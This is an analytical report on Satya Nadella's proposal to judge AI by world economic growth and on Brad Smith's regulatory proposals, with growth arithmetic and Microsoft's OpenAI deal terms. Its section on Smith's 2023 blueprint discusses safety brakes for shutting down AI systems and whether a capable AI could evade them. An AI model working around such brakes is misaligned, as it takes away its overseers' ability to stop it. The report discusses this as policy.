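# Satya Nadella and Brad Smith of Microsoft on judging AI by economic growth

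## The two men, their company and the economic terms they use

Satya Nadella and Brad Smith are senior executives of Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company. Both have argued that artificial intelligence has to prove useful in the wider economy. In February 2025 Nadella said that the real benchmark for AI was a world economy growing at 10% a year, a proposal this report calls the growth test. Smith asked governments in 2023 to license the most powerful AI models, but by 2025 he was mostly asking them for infrastructure, skills and wide adoption. The two men use the same economic terms, Nadella to argue about how to judge AI and Smith to argue about what governments should do with it.

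Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, came to Microsoft from Sun Microsystems in the early 1990s and has run the company since 2014. He is responsible for what it builds and how much it spends. Smith, the vice chair and president, is a lawyer who makes the company's case to legislatures and regulators. Microsoft's list of his posts from 2023 covers subjects from AI legislation to the purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard, for which he was then seeking approval from the British competition authority. Neither man is a disinterested witness, and neither is an economist, as Nadella said of himself in the February 2025 interview.

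Their main statements, in order:

- May 25, 2023: Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, introduced Microsoft's blueprint for regulating the technology.
- January 3, 2025: Smith set out his hopes for the incoming US administration in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025).
- February 2025: Nadella gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Satya Nadella*.
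- May 8, 2025: Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, testified to the US Senate's commerce committee.
- June 2026: Nadella warned about dominance in AI, as Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*. A week later came his remarks on public consent, in Revell's *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026).
- July 2026: Smith criticised the way Washington regulates AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*.
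- September 2026: Nadella spoke in Seattle about spreading the benefits of AI across countries, the subject of Prokerala's *India's AI dividend must reach everyone*.
- October 2026: Smith called for global rules and safety standards. The coverage includes Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026) and Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).
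- December 2026: Nadella published an essay on what AI costs and what a task is worth, which Constantin (2026) covered in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a year. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. For example, the price of a loaf of bread already covers the flour the baker bought to make it, so the flour is not added separately. GDP also includes investment, so a new data centre adds to world GDP in the year it is built, whether or not anyone later uses it.

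Real growth is the rise in GDP after adjusting for price increases. If a country's output sells for 5% more than last year's and prices have risen 3%, real growth is about 2%.

Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. An economy grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour, and its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of hours plus that of output per hour. The statistics count only human hours, so software that takes over someone's whole job raises measured productivity if output does not fall.

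A general-purpose technology raises productivity across most of the economy. In his Senate testimony, Smith gave electricity, machine tools and digital computing as examples and included AI among them. The gains depend on more than the invention itself. Microsoft (2025), introducing Smith's January post, named new infrastructure and people with the right skills as two requirements.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. Smith discussed it at CSIS, a Washington research institute, in *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). Diffusion can lag far behind invention. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in December 2026 that less than 10% of individuals use AI every day. Most firms that have adopted AI have not yet reorganised their work around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth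 projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most or all human cognitive work. The differences between definitions matter, because "most" is a much lower bar than "all", and being able to do the work in principle is some way from actually doing it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Measuring this requires someone to decide which work counts, at what price, and who does the counting. A laboratory that announces AGI is therefore partly judging its own work, and Nadella exploits this weakness in his proposal.

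### What 10% would mean

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to an economy already enlarged by earlier growth. An economy of size Y that grows at an annual rate g reaches Y × (1 + g)^t after t years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

In the interview, Patel used a round figure of $100 trillion for the world economy. After ten years, that would become about $134 trillion at 3% real growth and about $259 trillion at 10%. The difference, about $125 trillion, is larger than the starting economy. The economy would double in about 23 years at 3% and about 7 years at 10%. In those 23 years, the faster economy would grow more than ninefold. Patel described 10% growth as an extra $10 trillion of value every year. That is right only for the first year, and about $3 trillion of it would have come anyway at 3% growth.

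The newest official figures are far below 10%. The table combines the OECD's forecasts, from Xinhua, with forecasts the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October 2026. The IMF figures come from Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) and China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

| Real growth | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
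|---|---|---|---|
| World (IMF, October 2026) | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| World (OECD, December 2026) | – | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Advanced economies (IMF) | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| United States (IMF) | – | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Euro area (IMF) | – | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| India (IMF) | – | 7.0% | 7.0% |

World growth is a little slow by past standards. The IMF put the average for 2000 to 2019 at 3.7%, in a summary that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, reposted in 2025. India is the only economy in the table that comes near Nadella's number. Economists usually explain such rates in poorer countries as catching up, because firms there can adopt methods that already exist elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

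Nadella told Patel that the developed world was growing at about 2% and suggested that this came to zero after inflation. But the 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so the acceleration he wants, though still enormous, would start from a somewhat higher rate than he thought.

The OECD estimates, according to Xinhua, that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. If the top of that range applied to the whole world and came entirely on top of the 3.3% forecast, growth would be 3.9%, and after ten years a $100 trillion economy would reach about $147 trillion instead of $138 trillion. That growth would still fall far short of Nadella's test. However, the estimate starts from present levels of adoption, so it is a poor guide to the effects of systems much more capable than today's, or of firms that have rebuilt themselves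 around them.

### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft earns money when people use AI, largely regardless of who built the model. Its cloud service, Azure, rents out computing capacity and storage. Its workplace software includes Copilot, an AI assistant that companies pay for by the seat. By October 2026, Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion and Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy*.

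Nadella told Patel that AI agents increase demand for computing. A person who runs a program uses a certain amount of computing, but a person who sets an agent to work starts a program that starts many others, each of which needs processors and storage. This brings business to the few companies that run data centres on Azure's scale, and Nadella called these workloads "manna from heaven". He also doubted that any one company would dominate the market for models, since corporate buyers insist on several suppliers and open-source alternatives limit the power of closed ones. In such a market, models get cheaper, everybody uses them, and the owner of the data centres does well.

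When Nadella said this, Microsoft had recently reported yearly AI revenue of $13 billion. A month earlier, Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is 'the electricity of our age'* (2025) had reported that the company was preparing to spend $80 billion, about six times as much. That spending pays off only if demand follows, so Microsoft's investment depends on the same use across the economy that Nadella says to watch.

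Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its largest backer, and in return received rights to its technology. As of February 2025, Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms still covered only technology from before OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. A declaration by the board could have shut Microsoft out of whatever OpenAI built next.

The board may not have been entirely free to decide. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits. If so, they had an economic yardstick for AGI before Nadella publicly proposed his. Theirs was also far less demanding, since $100 billion is 0.1 percent of one year's output in a $100 trillion economy.

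All this gave Nadella a commercial reason to belittle AGI announcements when he dismissed them as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". That reason does not make him wrong, and later changes to the contract have removed most of it.

The first came in October 2025, when the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, as Ticong (2025) described in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms, Microsoft would still lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. Its rights to models and products ran to 2032.

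The latest terms date from April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft pays no revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI may now sell through any cloud provider, though its products still normally appear first on Azure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone and that Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder.

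A shareholder would probably gain if people came to believe that OpenAI had built AGI, because the shares would rise. So the incentive Nadella had when he made his remark in early 2025 has weakened and may even have reversed, but his interest in wide use of AI is as strong as ever.

### Growth as a test and growth as an aim

An argument about AI can use economic growth in two ways. One is as evidence, as when someone claims that AI rivals the Industrial Revolution and a sceptic replies that the statistics should then show it. Whether the sceptic is right depends on facts such as how fast AI diffuses, what GDP leaves out and what else was affecting the economy at the time. Even an environmentalist who hopes the economy will shrink can use growth as evidence in this way.

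Growth can also serve as the goal. A government that makes growth the overriding aim of its AI policy has decided to put growth first when it conflicts with something else, such as a safety test that would delay a product or a town's opposition to a data centre. That decision rests on a judgement about what matters, which growth figures cannot settle.

Accepting economic growth as a test of AI's power is different from ranking growth above everything else. An official could accept the test, see world economic growth reach 10%, conclude that AI is as powerful as its makers say, and want stricter rules for that reason. Her colleague could rank growth above everything and still reject the test, because an AI system might be capable of terrible harm years before it had any effect on GDP.

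Nadella treats growth as both an aim and a form of evidence within a single answer. He told Patel "We have a real growth challenge," which is a reason for wanting growth, and moments later called growth "the real benchmark", which is a claim about evidence. Smith's January 2025 post treats growth as an aim. It presents AI as a possible foundation for America's economic success over the next quarter century, and a reader could share that hope without having decided how to tell whether it had come true.

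## Nadella's argument that growth is the test of AI

Nadella proposed the growth test in answer to a question about Microsoft's sales. Patel had worked out that the company's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would reach $130 billion in about four years if it kept growing at the same pace, and he asked what Microsoft would do with that much intelligence. Nadella replied that the first thing to look at was GDP. Set out in steps, which he did not do himself, his argument goes like this:

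1. The AI industry compares its technology to the Industrial Revolution.
2. A technology that important should make economies grow much faster.
3. The rich economies are still growing slowly.
4. So AI has not yet earned the comparison, and a laboratory cannot earn it by announcing that it has reached AGI.

The argument judges AI companies by their own boast, so it has much less force against someone who makes no such boast, such as a researcher who calls a system AGI because of its test results and expects the economy to take decades to catch up. The second step also gives no date by which the growth should appear. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity growth before about 1830. An observer in 1800 who expected quick results would have dismissed the steam engine. Nadella expected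 the growth from AI to come, and he was criticizing people who claimed success before it did.

He added that "the big winners here are not going to be tech companies". Firms in other industries would gain more, by buying cheap and abundant intelligence and using it to get more done. Yet a few minutes earlier he had told Patel, with some confidence, that the companies running the largest data centres would do well. Both can be true if those companies earn a small share of a very large gain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, its effects should be easier to see in the national accounts than in Microsoft's profits.

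Nadella also said that the growth could not come only from the supply side. Companies can build data centres in the hope that customers will turn up, but eventually customers have to want what the data centres produce. This matters for the test because a building boom could raise the growth rate for several years before anyone had found much use for AI.

### Three growth figures and the Industrial Revolution

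Nadella mentioned growth of 10%, then 7%, then a developed world growing at 5% after inflation, and ended his answer with 10% for the whole world. Perhaps he was naming lower and lower thresholds, any of which he would accept as a revolution.

He may instead have meant 10% for the world and 5% for the rich countries, but then the rest of the world would have to grow implausibly fast. Rich countries produce about 60% of world output at market exchange rates, so at 5% growth they would contribute 3 of the 10 percentage points. The remaining 40% of the world economy would have to grow 17.5% a year to contribute the other 7. China has not grown that fast in any year since its reforms began in 1978.

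Nadella's slip about inflation suggests another reading. To get from 2% growth to zero, he must have subtracted about two points for inflation. Subtracting two points from 7% gives 5%, which matches his figures. On this reading, the 7%, and perhaps the 10%, describe growth before adjusting for inflation, and the target for rich countries is 5% real growth. That is about two and a half times their present rate, which would be an enormous change but is a much easier test.

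Patel took the 10% as real growth, since he converted it into $10 trillion of extra value, and Nadella did not correct him. Nadella later joked that Microsoft would be fine because the world was going to grow at 10%. The fairest reading of his proposal is therefore 10% real growth in the world economy, but the 5% is the only figure that Nadella both adjusted for inflation and tied to a group of countries.

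British growth during the Industrial Revolution was well below these figures. Crafts and his fellow historian Knick Harley put it at well under 1% a year between 1760 and 1780, about 1.3% over the next two decades and about 2% from 1801 to 1831. Even the older and higher estimates, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, reach only about 3% for the last of these periods. Much of this growth came from a rising population, and output per person rose by half a percent a year or less. So "Industrial Revolution type of growth", taken literally, is slower than the world's growth now, and Britain in 1830 would have fallen far short of Nadella's test. The period was revolutionary because growth continued for generations and eventually far exceeded population growth.

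A better defence of the 10% figure, which Nadella did not make, is that AI must speed up growth by as much as the Industrial Revolution did. British growth roughly tripled then, from about 0.7% to about 2%, and tripling today's world growth of a little over 3% would give about 10%. But Britain took around half a century to get there. If AI took as long, it could be as important as steam power and still not pass the test until the 2070s.

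### Patel's objections

Patel thought Microsoft was not spending like a company that believed in 10% growth. He asked why it would spend $80 billion on data centres and not $800 billion if AI might add trillions of dollars a year to world output and a shortage of computing power was the obstacle. Nadella accepted the reasoning but said that supply and demand have to match at some point. He watches what customers pay to run AI models, not what companies spend on training them. That revenue need not equal the investment in any one year, but he wants to see customers paying for what earlier investment built before he makes a bigger one.

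Patel countered that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, before there was any product to sell, and that nineteenth-century railway builders had not waited for ticket revenue. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella replied. He expected other companies and governments to build too much, and he looked forward to leasing their capacity in 2027 and 2028, when the overbuilding would have lowered prices.

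Patel was arguing from expected value that even a modest chance of such growth might justify a huge bet. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that the investment lifts world growth from 3% to 10%. In a $100 trillion economy the extra output in the first year would be $7 trillion, so the expected gain is $700 billion. To earn 10% a year on $800 billion, Microsoft would need $80 billion, or about 11% of that expected gain. Nordhaus's estimate is that innovators keep far less. By the fifth year the extra output would be about $45 trillion a year, and Microsoft would need less than 2% of the expected gain, though much of the original equipment would need replacing by then. The bet therefore depends on how soon the growth arrives and how much of it a data-centre owner can keep. Nadella's belief that most of the gains will go to other industries is a stronger reason for caution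 than the one he gave Patel.

Events so far support Patel on timing. Citing what Microsoft executives had told Business Insider, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July 2026 Microsoft was so short of computing power that it served its own Copilot before Azure's customers. The shortage does not show that spending ten times as much would have paid off, and Nadella may still get the cheap capacity, which he had expected only in 2027 and 2028.

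Later in the interview Patel argued that 10% growth would require something like AGI anyway. He put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year. AI that added tens of trillions of dollars to output would be doing work on a similar scale, so it would have to replace or supplement human labour very widely.

Economists' standard equation for growth supports him. In Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours of human work and A is the efficiency with which capital and labour are combined. The exponent 0.6 matches the share of output that Patel assigned to wages. If hours stay flat while output and capital both grow at 10%, capital accounts for 0.4 × 10, or 4 points of growth, and the other 6 must come from efficiency. In recent decades, efficiency gains in rich countries have added about 1 point a year at best. The obvious way around this is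 for machines to do the work now done by people, so that the number of people no longer limits the supply of labour. That is more or less what Patel meant by AGI.

Nadella did not dispute the reasoning, but turned to what would happen to wages. When Patel came back to AGI near the end, Nadella objected to the definition, saying that cognitive labour is not a fixed quantity. Once an AI agent sorts his email, he has the new task of reviewing the three drafts the agent flags as important. Patel asked whether AI could ever do that too. Nadella said it might, but then there would be a third task.

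Patel pointed out that horses can still cross terrain that cars cannot, but there are no longer millions of jobs for them. Nadella answered that people had valued cognitive labour in its present narrow sense for only about 200 years, and that humans would keep their agency alongside powerful machines. This does not explain why the third task, or the thirtieth, should always go to a person, though it may be a good answer about what makes human life worthwhile. If Patel is right, an economy that passes the growth test will very probably contain something that deserves to be called AGI, and the remaining disagreement is about who gets to announce it and when.

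### What Nadella expects to slow AI down

Nadella expects firms to be slow to change how they work. His example was how a multinational company made forecasts before personal computers. Faxes went round, someone turned them into a memo, people entered numbers, and the forecast might be ready in time for the next quarter. Then somebody put a spreadsheet in an email and the whole procedure changed. He thinks AI requires firms to rebuild their sales, finance and supply chain processes in a similar way. He compared this to lean manufacturing, in which factories search a process from end to end for waste, and said it would take time.

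Nadella also expects the law to hold AI back. Legal systems assume that humans own property, have rights and are liable for what they do. He told Patel that nobody can deploy a powerful AI system today unless a human takes responsibility for it, so the problem of runaway AI would reach the courts first. Patel asked whether another country might have looser laws, and Nadella said that the world knows how to deal with rogue states. That is a weak reply, because a country that let AI systems run businesses under lenient liability rules would be more like a tax haven than a rogue state, and other governments have found tax havens hard to stop.

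Nadella thinks wages could also limit deployment. He argued that a democracy cannot stay stable if capital earns a return and labour earns none. Work that is highly paid today might become a commodity, and people would have to start valuing other kinds of work, such as physical therapy. He admitted that this might be naive.

This weakens the fourth step of his argument. If firms, courts and voters can each hold AI back, we can infer little from slow growth about how capable the technology is. A system might be able to do every office job in the world and leave GDP almost unchanged for years, because nobody had reorganized office work or settled who is liable for the system's mistakes. Nadella could reply that he cares about what AI does for people, not what it could do in principle. That is reasonable, but the growth test would then measure how widely and how well people use AI, and a laboratory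 could fail it even if its claims about its model were true.

Unlike the wage problem, the other two obstacles should shrink with time, because companies learn and legislatures can rewrite liability law. If growth comes from replacing workers, political resistance will increase as the growth rate approaches 10%.

### The growth test since February 2025

Nadella still holds that AI must prove valuable outside the AI industry, but he has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how fast the economy has to grow, what could go wrong and who is to blame if growth does not come.

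In November 2025 Nadella returned to Patel's podcast and said that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that it was still early. He said real economic growth would appear only after firms had changed their work and workflows. With luck, he thought, the kind of change that took 200 years in the Industrial Revolution might take about 20 this time. This partly supplied the missing date, and it made slow growth in 2025 look less damning.

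At Davos in January 2026, Nadella warned that the industry must do something useful with AI or "quickly lose social permission" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*). He argued that the public would let companies use electricity, a scarce resource, to produce AI output only if that output improved things like health, education and business competitiveness.

He had used the same phrase with Patel a year earlier, when he said society would not give permission to unleash something dangerous. At Davos, he argued that the AI industry could lose permission merely by being useless. In June 2026 he extended the idea to employment, and Revell reported his warning that the public would not tolerate companies that present AI as a way to eliminate jobs.

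In an essay published on June 14, 2026, Nadella addressed who gets the gains from AI. He feared that companies in every sector would cede their value to a few AI models, and wrote that there was "no societal permission" for AI that hollows out whole industries. According to Moore, he likened the moment to the early years of globalisation. The comparison is awkward for the growth test, because globalisation raised world output while some manufacturing towns lost their main employers. Later that month, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reported him saying that AI should benefit everyone and not just a few powerful firms "eating up the economy".

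Nadella's remedy in the essay was for each firm to build its own learning system, which would combine its employees' knowledge with AI and not depend on any one model. He called these systems "hill climbing machines", a name Microsoft had used the week before when it announced a set of models for businesses. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, pointed out that this remedy would suit Microsoft, because firms would rely on companies like it.

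Nadella used the 10% figure again that same month, in an interview with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. According to 虎嗅网's *纳德拉谈AI革命* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he dreamed of a world economy growing 10% a year if things went well, and thought that AI could help poorer countries catch up. He said this depended on whether people could overcome bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the limits on how much anyone can know and work out. He now presented 10% growth as a hope, whereas in February 2025 he had used it as a standard that AI companies had not met.

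In July 2026, Fareed Zakaria asked Nadella on CNN whether AI was a bubble. Nadella said that AI would raise productivity, and that the productivity had to turn into "very broad-based economic growth" that showed up in GDP. Otherwise, he said, "we're not going to have this movie end well". He gave no number in the remarks that Stanciuc quoted. He was using growth to judge whether the investment in AI would pay off, which concerns Microsoft's shareholders more than whether a model counts as AGI. The word "broad-based" matters because GDP can rise quickly while most people get very little of the increase.

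When asked in September whether AI laboratories should slow down, Nadella said that getting AI into wide use mattered most, according to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*.

In November, Nadella told reporters that, at least on the economy, he was "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that he described a model that learns everything it sees and can become a healthcare company, a bank or even a government. He said that if only one firm were left, it would be over for everyone. He also said that an economy with capital and no labour was "not an economy", and that no politician in a democracy could win an election on it.

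This is very different from Nadella's view in February 2025, when he doubted that any one company would dominate the market for models and expected governments to step in if AI became that powerful. He may have changed his mind because the models got much better. He also had a new competitor in Anthropic, which was releasing more products for office work, a core Microsoft business. The Verge's reporter had asked him to expand on an answer about Anthropic. His fear about labour has changed less, as he had told Patel much the same thing in milder words.

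### How much intelligence a task is worth

Nadella's latest statement on the subject, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes building intelligence from building with it. "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it," he writes, and he compares progress on the first without the second to a railroad to nowhere. Patel had earlier cited the railways as an example of bold investment, and Nadella had brought up the money people lost on them.

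He takes his method from a 1961 paper by the economist George Stigler about how long a buyer should keep looking for a better price. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200. A buyer who asks one seller can expect to pay $150. The lower of two quotes averages about $133, the lowest of three $125 and the lowest of four $120. If each quote takes $6 worth of the buyer's time, the buyer should stop after the third, which saves about $8, because a fourth would save only $5. Searching saves the most when prices vary a lot and the purchase is large.

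Nadella wants firms to buy intelligence in the same way, using a more capable model, or letting it work longer, only until the extra cost equals the extra value of the result. Stigler's buyer knows how prices are spread, but a firm often doesn't know what a better model would find. Nadella partly addresses this by advising firms to start each project with the most capable model they have, record what it does, and write tests based on the business result they want. They can then see which cheaper models pass and send only the difficult cases to the expensive ones.

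Nadella's main example is a system for processing trade claims that Microsoft built with Unilever, the consumer goods company. The team started with a frontier model and used the records to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These did about as well on the same benchmark at "a fraction of the cost". He also describes small "decision engines" that choose among fixed options in milliseconds, and a GitHub coding product that combines several models. All the examples come from Microsoft and its customers, and he gives no figures for the savings, so they illustrate the method but don't show how much it is worth across an economy.

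In February 2025, Nadella cited slow growth against people who made large claims for their models. In the essay, he says that models are already capable enough for much everyday office work, and that automating a routine procedure doesn't require one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, better models alone will not produce the growth he wants. Much will depend on the firms that use them, so slow growth could reflect how those firms work rather than what the models can do. He wants firms to redesign procedures built around the limits of human time and attention, and to check that every AI system they deploy delivers a result they can verify.

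A manager can run that check in a few weeks, but nobody can run it on world GDP that quickly. Even so, a thousand firms could pass the check without the economy growing much faster. When a company processes its claims more cheaply, it frees some people and money, and output rises only if they are used to produce something else.

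## Smith's programme, from licensing in 2023 to adoption in 2025

Nadella's December essay advised managers, while Smith advises governments, whose schools, power lines and laws affect how fast firms can change. His requests to governments changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

### The 2023 blueprint

The blueprint that Smith introduced in May 2023 made five proposals:

1. Governments should build on the safety frameworks they already had. NIST, the US standards agency, had issued one for managing AI risks that January. Microsoft promised to follow it and wanted companies selling critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they did too.
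2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, should have safety brakes.
3. Legal duties should match the layers of the technology, from data centres up to applications. The licensing scheme belongs here.
4. Companies should publish more about their AI systems, and universities and non-profits should get access to computing power.
5. Governments and companies should use AI together against social problems, much as they had worked together to defend Ukraine from Russian cyberattacks.

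A safety brake would let people shut down a system that behaved in unintended ways. The government would decide which systems needed one, developers would build it in, and operators would test it regularly. The data centre would have a second way to intervene in case the first failed. Smith's model was Elisha Otis, who cut the cable of his own lift in front of a crowd in 1854 to show that the brake would catch it. In this story the safety device sped up adoption, because people had been afraid of lifts and cities could not have tall buildings until that changed.

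Smith expected readers to ask whether an AI system more capable than people could work around its brakes. He replied that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, and found them unable to evade human control. Those tests covered only the models of 2023, and he proposed licensing for later ones.

### How licensing would have worked

Smith thought existing law was enough for many uses of AI. A bank that discriminates by race when it grants mortgages breaks the law whether or not a machine made the decision. He wanted new law for the most powerful models and for the data centres that run them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before. Microsoft endorsed the idea and called for a new regulator to run it.

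The scheme would have applied to what Smith called highly capable models, a small number at the frontier. The regulator would at first identify them by the amount of computing used in training, which is fairly easy to measure. Smith admitted that this was an imperfect guide and would become less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. He wanted to move quickly to a threshold based on what a model can do, especially in areas that matter for safety and security.

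A model's capabilities are a better guide to its danger than the amount of computing used to train it. But Smith also wanted developers to notify the regulator before a large training run, when there would be no model to test, so his proposal would still have needed some measure of the planned computing.

After giving notice, the developer would look for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and its own staff and outside experts would test the model before release. The licence would permit particular uses, and monitoring would continue after release.

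The data centre would need a licence too. Its operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and might have to report any computing use large enough to be a major training run. This would give the regulator another source of information if a developer did not disclose a model, since training on that scale is hard to hide from the operator. The system that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa, for example, had more than 10,000 advanced processors.

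Smith borrowed another part of the scheme from banking's "know your customer" rule, which makes it harder to launder money by requiring banks to check who their customers are. He extended the rule to cloud, customer and content, and called the result KY3C. Developers would have to know that a licensed data centre was running their model. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with customers would have to know who they were. Video or audio made by AI would carry a label so that the public could identify it.

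Licensing can also protect companies that already have licences. The economist George Stigler, whose work on search Nadella later borrowed, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Tests and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they take a larger share of the small company's money. Microsoft stood to gain as OpenAI's largest backer and as an owner of data centres that would probably qualify for licences. It also offered to help governments set the threshold for requiring a licence, which would have given it a say in which rivals needed one.

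Smith answered that the scheme would reach only a few models and leave the "rich ecosystem" of others alone. Developers could choose among several licensed data centres or build their own. This is a good answer for a start-up with a modest model, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would still need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

It also does little for developers of open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, so a rule confining the most powerful models to licensed data centres would in practice forbid their open release. That might be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but the loss of competition would still be a drawback.

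### Growth in the 2023 blueprint

Smith was already using economic growth to make his case. His foreword includes a chart of world GDP over the last two thousand years, and he wrote that prosperity had grown at an accelerating rate since movable-type printing arrived. The chart makes the rise in prosperity look steeper than it was, because total GDP also rises with population, and the world has about twenty times as many people as in 1450. Right after the chart, Smith turned to safeguards and warned against repeating the early enthusiasm for social media.

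Later in the blueprint he wrote that Europe embraced the printing press while the Ottoman Empire mostly banned it. By 1500 the Dutch were reading more books per person than anyone else, and he thought it no coincidence that they soon led in economic innovation.

The Ottoman half of the story is doubtful. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, and the historian Kathryn Schwartz has found little good evidence that the sultans banned printing. The European half has better support. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with a press in the 1400s grew about 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities.

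Smith told the printing story to introduce his safety brakes. He believed that societies do best when they both accept a new technology and control it, so in 2023 he saw no conflict in asking for both growth and a regulator.

### The case for diffusion

Smith published his January 2025 post on the first day of the new Congress, about two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began, as GeekWire noted. In it he asked for investment in research and infrastructure, training in AI skills and help with exports. He repeated the argument in more detail in his Senate testimony in May.

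Smith told the senators that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that adopt it most quickly and widely, not necessarily those that invent it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding had made a similar case in a 2024 book. Smith's examples were ironworking in Britain, electricity and machine tools in the United States, and later chips and software, also in the United States. In the January post, he had credited training in all three cases. British ironworkers learned through apprenticeships and technical associations, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers and later programmers.

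Only the second example separates use from invention. Michael Faraday built the first electric generator in London, but the United States did more with electricity. In the other two cases, the country that spread the technology had also invented much of it. Ding's example of Japan is better. Japan was a leading producer of electronics in the 1980s, but it used computers less widely than the United States and never overtook it.

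Even so, the argument is plausible. The inventor of a better motor profits from selling it, but a country that installs motors in all its factories raises the output of every one. Nadella's belief that most of the gains from AI will go to firms outside the technology industry is the same idea applied to companies.

The argument fits less well with Smith's talk of a race against China. If countries gain mainly by using AI, a hospital in Kenya that uses it takes nothing from one in Ohio. Smith needed a separate argument, about lock-in, to explain why America has to win. China's government had subsidised sales of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and many developing countries had built their networks on it. He expected the same to happen with AI.

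Smith said at a U.S. Senate hearing that the winner of the AI race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live in neither China nor the United States, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. This is a reason to care about American sales and influence, but it has much less to do with whether American firms become more productive.

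### What Smith asked for in 2025

When a senator asked the witnesses to say in five words or fewer what they needed from government, Smith said "More electricians" and "Broader AI education". He estimated that the country would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over ten years, and he wanted federal apprenticeship money and tax incentives to help pay for it.

He also wanted a modern electricity grid and faster federal permits, with one agency in charge of each application. Microsoft usually got its state and local permits in six to nine months, he said, but the federal permit for building on wetlands often took 18 to 24 months. His other requests included more money for basic research, public access to government data for training AI, and AI teaching in schools and community colleges.

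Smith wanted government agencies to use AI, partly to help it spread. His evidence that this would benefit them was thin. He cited a six-week trial at the Texas transportation department in which participants saved, by their own estimate, an average of 12 hours a week on routine tasks. He did not say what they did with that time.

He objected to the export caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The caps limited how many advanced chips most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India, could buy. Smith supported the rule's security standards for data centres, which were meant to keep chips from reaching China, but he wanted the caps removed because he thought they gave about 120 countries reason to believe they could not rely on American suppliers. Microsoft had an obvious interest in removing them, since it was building AI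 infrastructure in more than forty countries. Five days after the hearing, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

### Reversal or change of audience

Smith described AI as a stack of technologies in both periods, but for different purposes. In 2023 the layers showed where the law should apply. In 2025 they formed what he called a flywheel. Data centres make it possible to build models, developers use the models to build applications, and customers who pay for the applications bring in the money for more data centres. His requests changed along with the picture:

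| | May 2023 | January and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful models | A licence to develop or deploy them | No request for a licence |
| Data centres | A licence to host those models | Faster federal permits and a bigger grid |
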